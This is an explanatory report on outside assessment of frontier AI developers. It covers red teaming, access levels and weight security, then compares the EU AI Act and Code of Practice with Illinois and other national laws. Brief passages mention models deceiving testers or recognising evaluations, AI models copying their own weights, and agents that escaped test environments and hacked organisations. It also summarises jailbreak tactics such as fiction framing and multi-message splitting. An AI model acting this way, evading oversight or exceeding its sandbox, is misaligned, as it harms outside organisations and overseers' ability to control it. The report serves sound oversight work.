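# Third-Party Security Assessment of Frontier AI Developers: Legal Duties and Market Incentives

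## What is assessed, by whom and with what access

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies train them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each developer knows far more about its models than outsiders do, because it holds the test results, the records of past failures and the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. Customers, insurers and governments must decide whether to believe what the developer tells them about safety and security. In a third-party assessment, an outside person or organisation, called the assessor, examines a model or its developer.

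Lawmakers and researchers define frontier models differently. Several US laws use a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer to count a model as frontier for as long as its performance is no more than a year behind the best, because abilities bear more directly on risk than computing power does. They also explain why developers cannot just publish everything and let the public judge. Some of the information outsiders would need, such as how a safeguard works, would also help attackers, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret.

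### The model and the company

Assessors who examine a model test what it can do, what it tends to do and whether its safeguards work. For example, they may test whether it can find a flaw in widely used software and write the code to exploit it, or whether it deceives people when that helps it finish a task. They may also test whether its filters still block a request for help with a pathogen when the request is disguised as a school exercise.

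An assessor examining the company itself looks at how easily a thief or a disgruntled employee could copy the model weights, whether the closed environments used to test AI agents actually contain them, and what staff do with unreleased models. The assessor also looks at who can stop a release and what happened when somebody tried.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the company's side again into technical systems (access controls, logging, incident response) and governance (board oversight, release decisions, escalation). They consider findings about a model the most direct signal of danger, but also the quickest to go out of date, because users keep inventing new ways around the safeguards and developers keep changing the model. They put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days. Findings about governance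 last longer because governance changes slowly, and they require expertise that is less scarce, but they are further from the source of the danger.

An assessor can easily mistake a correct finding about one part for a finding about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Even if a developer's public chatbot is well controlled, the developer may be running an internal research model with wider permissions and fewer filters, or may give the chatbot a new tool the week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful task in one conversation may still complete it when software strings many small actions together. Defending the public service well also does not protect the model's weights if they sit on a poorly defended server behind it. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier developers that have already had research secrets stolen.

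They conclude that assessors should examine the company as a whole. This seems correct for claims about a company's overall risk, but other assessments can be narrower. A hospital that wants to know how often a chatbot invents drug doses does not need the developer's board minutes. The problem is that, by their account, outside assessors at the end of 2025 concentrated heavily on what models can do and relatively rarely looked at safeguards, platform controls or the company's safety culture.

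### Five kinds of check and what a clean result means

Developers usually use "evaluation" in a narrow sense, to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An assessor might give a model a series of hacking exercises and count how many it solves. If it solves few, the assessor can report that these methods, in the time available, found no sign that the model could reliably help with cyberattacks. This doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability, because better prompts, more attempts or extra software around the model might have revealed it. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested, a concern the assessor Apollo Research raised in 2025 about the low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

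Red teaming is an attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. Testers adapt to the model's responses instead of following a fixed list of questions. If the model refuses a request, they might recast it as fiction, try another language, or spread it over ten innocent-looking messages. Results depend on the testers' skill, so a clean result means only that these particular people failed with this much effort. A small team's failure over a few days is weak evidence that the product will withstand millions of users, some of whom can spend months trying.

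A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a company's computer systems. According to *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the testers use the tools and techniques of a real adversary. A firm might start from one employee's laptop and see whether it can reach the servers that hold the model weights. Guidance from Cybertzar says a well-scoped test can give confidence that the tested components had no common or publicly known vulnerabilities at the time. That confidence doesn't extend to untested components, unknown vulnerabilities or later dates. The British government's guide *Penetration testing* (2016) therefore advises teams to add exploratory testing for flaws that more advanced attackers could exploit.

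In an audit, the assessor checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard and signs a conclusion. The standard may be a law or the developer's own frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how it identifies and limits severe risks. For example, if the framework promises that a safety committee will approve the test results before any model is released, the auditor picks some releases, reads the decision records, repeats a few of the tests and talks to the people who gave approval. A clean result means that the developer kept its promise in the cases the auditor looked at. It doesn't show whether the promise was adequate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well, because verifying a claim as empty as "we thought about safety" has little value. Auditors also catch mistakes more readily than fraud. In finance, the public tends to believe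 that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors see their task as more limited.

Certification ends in a third party's formal statement about a product, process or person, according to the Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches*. Frontier developers display certificates for ISO standards and reports under SOC 2, an American scheme for examining a service company's controls. A customer can infer from these that somebody checked certain general security controls and found them in order, but not whether the model can help build a weapon. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance of any kind covered a developer's wider governance or its compliance with its own safety framework.

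All these methods rely on samples. The NCSC's *Vendor Security Assessment*, on judging suppliers of technical equipment, concedes that tests and spot checks "will always be fallible" because they yield only examples of how a supplier behaves. It recommends continuing to check for years and recording good and bad practice, which is hard to do with a model that a developer replaces within months.

### Who does the checking

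NIST, the US standards agency, classifies assessors by their role in a sale. The first party is the supplier, such as a developer testing its own model. The second party is the buyer or user, such as a bank trying out a model before signing a contract. A third party is independent of both and has no stake in their dealings. NIST lists government separately because of its role in regulation.

Taken strictly, a condition of "no interest" might exclude an assessor that hopes the developer will hire it again next year. Writers on AI generally use "third party" more loosely, to mean any outside organisation, including governments, and then argue about how independent each one is.

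Some arrangements don't fit these categories well. An internal audit department consists of employees, but it reports to the board and, at least formally, may see everything. Gomez and colleagues think it could supply the wide view of the company that outside assessors lack, while Brundage and colleagues do not consider it independent enough to convince outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors, have tested each other's models. A third-party assessor may also rely on the developer. In one assessment of an OpenAI model, the non-profit METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

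Several kinds of outsiders assess frontier AI developers. By January 2026, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. METR tests for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception. Irregular, a commercial firm, assesses how much models can do in cyberattacks. Accounting, law and certification firms know how to examine records and controls, though probably few have much practice testing frontier models. Uninvited researchers buy access like any customer and publish what they find. They don't need the developer's permission, but they can examine only what the developer sells. Many of the invited assessors depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

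Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of this work under public supervision, arguing that governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. They may be right, but the paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could expect to receive some of that work.

### Steps of access

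What an assessor can find depends on the access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. It describes a series of increasing levels of access to the model.

| Access to the model | What the assessor can do | What stays hidden |
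|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the product on sale | Abilities that the product's safeguards mask; any danger before the public meets it |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers before release; sometimes read the model's written reasoning, switch off filters, or use a version without training to refuse | The model's internal workings; behaviour that no prompt happened to trigger |
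| Grey-box | See the probabilities behind each word and some internal activity; train the model further on the assessor's own data | Part of the internal workings |
| White-box | Read and alter the internal state; choose the training method; test the filters on their own | Little about the model, but possibly everything about the company |

Assessors with lower levels of access miss things for several reasons. The simplest is that an assessor who has only the finished product cannot easily tell whether the model is unable to explain how to make a toxin or is refusing to. Testing a version that was not trained to refuse settles the question.

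An assessor can also miss a dangerous answer by chance. Assessors can try only a tiny share of the practically endless possible prompts, and even the right prompt may not produce a rare answer. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an assessor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. With access to the model's probabilities, the assessor can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

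Safety training may also have hidden an ability without removing it. Anyone who stole the weights, or any customer the developer allows to train the model, could bring the ability back with a little further training. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internals and uncovered behaviour that prompting alone had missed.

Sources use the names of the access levels in the table differently. Charnock and colleagues count reading the model's written reasoning as black-box access, whereas the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as grey-box. If a report mentions only "grey-box access" and doesn't list what the developer provided, readers can't tell exactly what access the assessor had.

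The information that assessors receive about the model can vary just as much. At the least, a developer says only whether its own test results agree with the assessor's. A more forthcoming developer describes its methods and sample sizes. With the full reports and transcripts, the assessor can judge whether a low score came from a weak model or from weak testing. Disclosure about training data, safeguards, and the released product's settings and tools varies in the same way.

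Time is the scarcest of the three. External assessors had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues judge that assessors given three weeks or less usually have to reuse existing tests, because they have no time to design new ones or rerun tests that went wrong. Deep access is of little use if assessors lack the time to use it. A longer assessment, however, delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, leaving the assessor with findings about a version that nobody will use.

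None of this covers the company itself. To assess that, an assessor needs incident reports, decision logs, board minutes, records of how the developer used its computing power, and conversations with staff. Staff who took part in a release can tell the assessor how closely it followed the written procedures. If the computing records show that the chips did far more work than the declared training runs required, the developer may have an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, based partly on this kind of access. They acknowledge that accounting for computing power is technically hard and that in less thorough audits the assessor will probably have to rely on what the developer reports.

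Developers have reasons to limit access. A skilled assessor can work out details of a model's design from its output probabilities. Notes on how to bypass a safeguard are dangerous if they leak, and an assessor with several clients may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues believe that measures familiar from other industries can address most of these risks: confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, reading rooms on the developer's premises, and interfaces that let assessors study a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. This is convincing for documents and interviews, since banks and drug makers already open sensitive files to inspectors, but less so for the internals of a frontier model. When Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested protected hardware that shields each side's secrets from the other, they used only small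 systems that were not in commercial service.

### How well a developer guards its weights

The most detailed standard for protecting model weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. At SL1, a developer can probably stop amateurs. SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, and SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by the world's leading state hacking groups. SL5 is meant for the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Testing also becomes more demanding at higher levels. Internal reviews are enough at SL1, but external reviews become mandatory at SL2. At SL3, RAND expects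 an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted the levels to research know-how, which is harder to protect because some of it can leak in a short conversation.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND offers the levels as information for security teams and says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, is also Irregular's chief executive, so a commercial assessor helped write the scale. That is probably unavoidable in such a small field, and it is not evidence that the levels are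 wrong.

An assessor could give a developer an SL3 rating after a week of reading its paperwork or after months of trying to steal its model weights, and a reader who saw only the rating could not tell which. A law can require a developer to obtain such a rating, but when can outsiders trust the result?

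## What European Union law requires, with Britain, China and South Korea compared

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for frontier developers, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. Almost everything specific about outside assessors appears in the code, so whether a developer needs one depends partly on whether it signed the code.

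### Article 55 of the AI Act

The Act's strictest duties for AI models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risk that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in several US laws. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the Act's threshold within a few years.

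Article 55 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*) gives developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model. They must also report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

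The Article does not mention an outside assessor. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, treats internal testing and independent external testing as alternatives. Annex XI, which lists the documents a developer must keep, includes a description of "internal and/or external" adversarial testing. A developer that tested everything with its own staff could therefore argue that it had complied.

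The European Commission reads the Article more strictly. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, calls outside evaluators "a key element" of risk assessment and traces them to Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. That reading is defensible because, if good practice now includes independent testing, an assessment without it may be inadequate. But the Commission infers this from a general duty, and enforcement is too recent for a court to have settled the point.

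### Outside testing under the Code

The Code is much more explicit. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must have "independent external evaluators" test its model before release, in addition to its own tests. This duty applies separately to each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider at least four: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Few assessors are expert in all four, so a developer may well need several.

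Assessors qualify if they know the risk in question, have experience evaluating models, keep information secure and agree to protect the developer's secrets. To count as independent, an assessor must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control.

It is unclear whether a fee makes an assessor financially dependent on the developer. The Code does not forbid payment, and it lets the developer choose its assessor and only requires it to explain the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. An assessor that earns 5 per cent of its income from one developer looks independent, and one that earns 60 per cent hardly does, but the Code sets no threshold. The auditee-pays arrangement, in which the examined company chooses and pays its assessor, is therefore compatible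 with the Code, at least within limits that nobody has yet fixed.

The AI Office plans to score assessors on their qualifications and independence, and in July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission, the experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence, and the Office may still change its views. The Office selected participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them probably helped write the criteria on which it will later score them. It would have struggled to avoid this because so few specialists are available.

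The Code's chapter lists what assessors might need: the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, a version with the fewest safeguards, past test results and enough computing power. It also gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, far more than the week or so that outside assessors had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues are therefore slightly too harsh in objecting that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. But the list applies only "as appropriate", the 20 days are an example, and the developer makes the first judgement about both. The developer must at least describe to the AI Office what it provided, so the regulator can see when an assessor had little access or time.

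Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on sale, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days. Developers still write the criteria for selecting evaluators, but this provision could produce more independent findings than pre-release tests, because a university group with its own funding can take part without becoming the developer's contractor.

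### Weaker rules for outside security reviews

A signatory must also set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, among them AI models that try to copy their own weights. They must also include a criminal group with roughly ten experienced professionals, several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure, but no foothold in the company. Such a group closely resembles the outside attacker in RAND's SL3. The minimum does not include state hacking groups, but a developer must add any other attackers it expects.

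The Code requires less outside checking of security than of the model. Appendix 4.5 of the chapter sets the aim of outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", through regular independent reviews "as appropriate". A developer that trusts its own security team can reasonably conclude that it needs no review, although the companies that most need one may be those that overrate their teams. RAND, by contrast, expected external reviews from SL2 upward. The Code also lets developers replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective.

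A signatory is exempt from the security commitment for a model if the public can download a more capable one, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

The Code also has no equivalent of the audit duty in Illinois law. It lists third-party auditors among those who may share responsibility for checking a developer's risk management, but only "if available".

### How the testing clause changed in drafting

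The first draft, from November 2024, was shorter and vaguer. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office, which is the regulator, and by suitable third parties. That wording does not define "sufficient".

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. One was devoted to independent external assessment of systemic risk as a whole, including model evaluations. The final code's chapter for these developers has ten commitments. The clause on external testing before release moved to an appendix and now covers only model evaluations.

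The narrower wording matters because, between a test result and a release, a developer must estimate how likely harm is, judge how well its safeguards will hold and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The final text requires an outsider to help measure the model, but not to check the reasoning that follows. It is still more usable than the first draft because it defines independence and describes the resources that assessors should receive.

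### The two exemptions

A signatory can skip outside testing before release in two cases. The first is that it can't find a qualified assessor. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not regulate the terms offered to assessors, so a signatory that offers a low fee, a tight deadline and strict secrecy might receive no applications. The AI Office would then have to judge whether the search was genuine.

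The second exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. Retesting every minor update would waste the time of scarce specialists, but it is difficult to decide which updates count as minor.

Suppose that a developer released Model A in March after a full risk assessment with outside testers, and that the AI Office has its report. In September the developer wants to release Model B, a slightly improved version. Its own quick tests produce these invented scores out of 100:

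| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 80 | 81 |
| Biology relevant to weapons | 62 | 62 |
| Cyberattack exercises | 45 | 53 |

The chapter sets three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must not score higher on general ability or on the specific risk by more than a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

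For biological weapons, Model B probably qualifies, because its biology score is unchanged and the developer may disregard a one-point gain in general ability. For cyberattacks, an eight-point gain is hard to call negligible, so the developer should hire a cyber assessor but can skip the biology one. If Model B could also operate laboratory software, which Model A could not, the first and third conditions would be in doubt despite the identical biology scores, and the developer should probably hire a biology assessor too.

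At first, the developer alone chooses the quick tests, runs them and decides whether the differences matter. It must justify the exemption in its report to the AI Office, normally by the day of release. But if the Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit a shorter interim report, which need not include the argument for similarity, and send the full report up to 15 business days later. Model B could therefore be on sale for three weeks before any regulator saw why nobody outside the company had tested it.

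If a model is found to be similarly safe, the developer also does not have to give independent evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its report.

Small improvements can also add up. If Model C is compared with B, and D with C, each step may be negligible even though D is much more capable than A. The Code allows a model to serve as the reference only if it has "completed" the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. Arguably, a model that skipped outside testing has not completed the assessment, so the developer would have to compare D with A, but the Code doesn't make this explicit. Models from before July 2025 can serve as references even if no outsider ever examined them, though they are now so far behind that this will rarely help a frontier developer.

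### What signing the Code changes

Developers can comply with the Act without following the Code, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under Article 55(2), a signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes formal technical standards. This makes compliance easier to prove, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence. The Commission must show a breach of the Act, not just the Code, to fine a company, although it takes the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine.

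When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that had signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which includes the provisions on outside testing, and not the chapters on copyright and transparency. Meta signed none of it. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

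A company that hasn't signed the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information. Even companies that rejected the Code are therefore measured against it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, likewise writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers are expected to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters another way.

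Still, a non-signatory can point out that Article 55 doesn't mention outside assessors and offer a strong internal testing team instead, an argument that signatories have given up. The Commission would then have to explain why the internal team was inadequate. Kaplan's complaint has some merit, since Appendix 3.5 calls for something that the Article does not state.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

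The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it recalled.

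Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not show whether it has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint outside experts for this. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the detailed procedure, including rules on technical access to models, on 20 July 2026. The experts must be independent of every AI developer, a stricter condition than the Code's. The Commission also chooses them, so they have no reason to please the company they examine in the hope of being rehired. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) confirms that the scoring system for assessors hired by developers does not cover experts the Commission appoints.

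Staff shortages may limit these powers more than the law does. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit alone. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but the panel had only recently first met when enforcement began.

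The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the Office asked how developers protect their models, allow independent external testing and monitor models after release. The answers should give the Office its first systematic view of how much outside testing developers allow.

The AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations that summer. It did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU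 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the research exemption cover testing?

Any such investigation would face a dispute over the Act's scope. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market or into service, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product enters the market. He said that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

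The Commission answers that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this, since it covers risks that stem from a model's development. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

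The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about a system's intended purpose. Although the agents attacked real organisations, an agent that breaks out of a simulation by accident fits that definition poorly.

The Commission's case probably depends on which model escaped. If the model, or another version of it, was already on sale, the developer had continuing duties towards it and can't easily call the matter pure research. If the developer was preparing the model for release, the Commission can argue that the developer should already have been assessing its risks. The case is weakest for a research model that the developer never intended to sell, even though such a model may be the developer's most capable.

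Winning this dispute would not by itself bring in outside assessors. The chapter requires the full assessment, including outside testers, at least before a model goes on the market. During development, it requires only lighter tests, which are exempt from the rules on outside evaluation. A signatory could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before any independent assessor had to see it.

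### Britain, China and South Korea

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release by agreement with their developers. The Code's drafting chairs remarked in 2025 that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". It is a government body that developers neither own nor fund, but it depends on them for access. In September 2025, the British government published a roadmap for private assessors that proposed a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and eventually professional certification, together with an £11 million innovation fund. The roadmap did not require developers to hire assessors. British policy aims to improve the supply of independent assessors and leaves it to customers, investors and insurers to create demand for them.

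Under rules in force since August 2023, a company in China must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company may carry out the assessment itself or hire a third party. The internet regulator then reviews the filing and can test the service, which gives the state much more say over a release than the AI Office has.

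Much of the Chinese assessment, however, concerns the content of the service's answers. A 2024 technical standard called for companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering risks such as political content, discrimination and infringement of rights, and to obtain acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. A model could pass with a high score and still be good at writing cyberattacks. The rules also exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do not cover internal research models.

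South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. They may do all of this with their own staff. For "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring, companies should try to obtain verification or certification in advance, but the Act does not require them to obtain it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €18,000, and hiring an outside assessor could easily cost a frontier developer more than that. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

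## What US state laws and federal bills require

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement does not begin until January 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but a developer that uses none can comply by saying so. As of early December 2026, Congress was considering more demanding bills but had not passed any.

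### The audit clauses that California and New York dropped

California came close to requiring audits in 2024. Under SB 1047, developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits, and the attorney general could have obtained the full report on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and so might give the public a false sense of security. This objection concerns which models to regulate and would apply equally to a bill without audits.

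State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in 2025. That summer's version would still have required annual audits, though only from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before Newsom signed the bill in September. New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit clause before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.

Both states settled for requiring disclosure. A large developer must describe in its frontier AI framework how it approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply whether it gave an assessor three weeks with its model or gave nobody access, provided it reports this truthfully. Disclosure lets customers and journalists compare developers, but it gives a developer no legal reason to give outside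 assessors access.

Sources disagree on whether New York law requires an audit. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York requires a single audit once a developer is large enough. Two law firm publications, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), find no such duty. The law firms are probably right, since two New York legislators have introduced bills to add an annual check.

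### Who needs an auditor in Illinois, and who may be one

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers with less revenue don't need an auditor, but they must still publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents.

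The audit clause and penalties in the enacted law are the same as in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed in May. Legislators later deleted two sentences about modified models. Those sentences would have made clear that a company is not responsible, as the developer, for a version of its model that an unrelated company has altered, and that the second company is responsible if it meets the definition of a developer. Without them, a court may have to decide who must have a heavily modified open model audited.

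The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in a few specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which is clear in finance but vague for frontier AI safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend is still notoriously difficult.

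Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. An auditor therefore may not own the developer's shares or receive a bonus for a clean report. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells the developer millions of dollars' worth of consulting could serve as its auditor. The Act also does not limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor, or require a waiting period before an auditor's employee may take a job with the developer.

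### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use of models. A developer must write, publish and follow a framework. The Act lists the subjects a framework must address but mostly lets the developer decide how strict to be. A developer that follows a lax framework can therefore receive a clean report.

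Besides checking whether the developer kept its promises, the auditor must assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor checking compliance with that clause would compare executives' public statements with the company's own test results. By contrast, the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15, so the auditor has no express mandate to check whether the developer reported them.

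The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The clause doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer that wanted a narrow audit could argue that "materials" means documents.

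The signed report must also describe any material departures from the rules, recommend improvements, explain the methods and the information reviewed, name the people involved, and disclose their conflicts of interest. A developer that fails to have the audit done, misleads the public or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3 per cent. The Illinois Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

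### One developer's audit in 2028

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion publishes a framework in January 2028. In it, the developer promises that outside testers will examine every new model for biological risk before release, and that no more than 40 employees will be able to copy its model weights. It then asks three firms for proposals. One wants to interview 30 engineers, and another plans to work mainly from documents. The developer may pick either, and it agrees to a fixed fee with the firm that plans to rely on documents.

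The auditor spends the summer reading records at the developer's headquarters. It finds that the company released one of four models before the outside testers had finished, and that for two months 65 people could copy the weights. The auditor must decide whether these departures are "material" and whether the company has nonetheless "substantially complied", but the Act does not define either term.

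The developer receives the report on 1 October and must publish a summary and a redacted copy by 31 October. It keeps the finding about the early release but blacks out the passage about the weights, on the ground that publishing the passage would help attackers. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the same redacted copy.

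If state officials ask to see more, the Act entitles them to the report "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes hold an unredacted copy, because they exempted such copies from freedom-of-information requests. The attorney general might obtain the unredacted report during a lawsuit, but would first need enough evidence to sue. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full report without a lawsuit.

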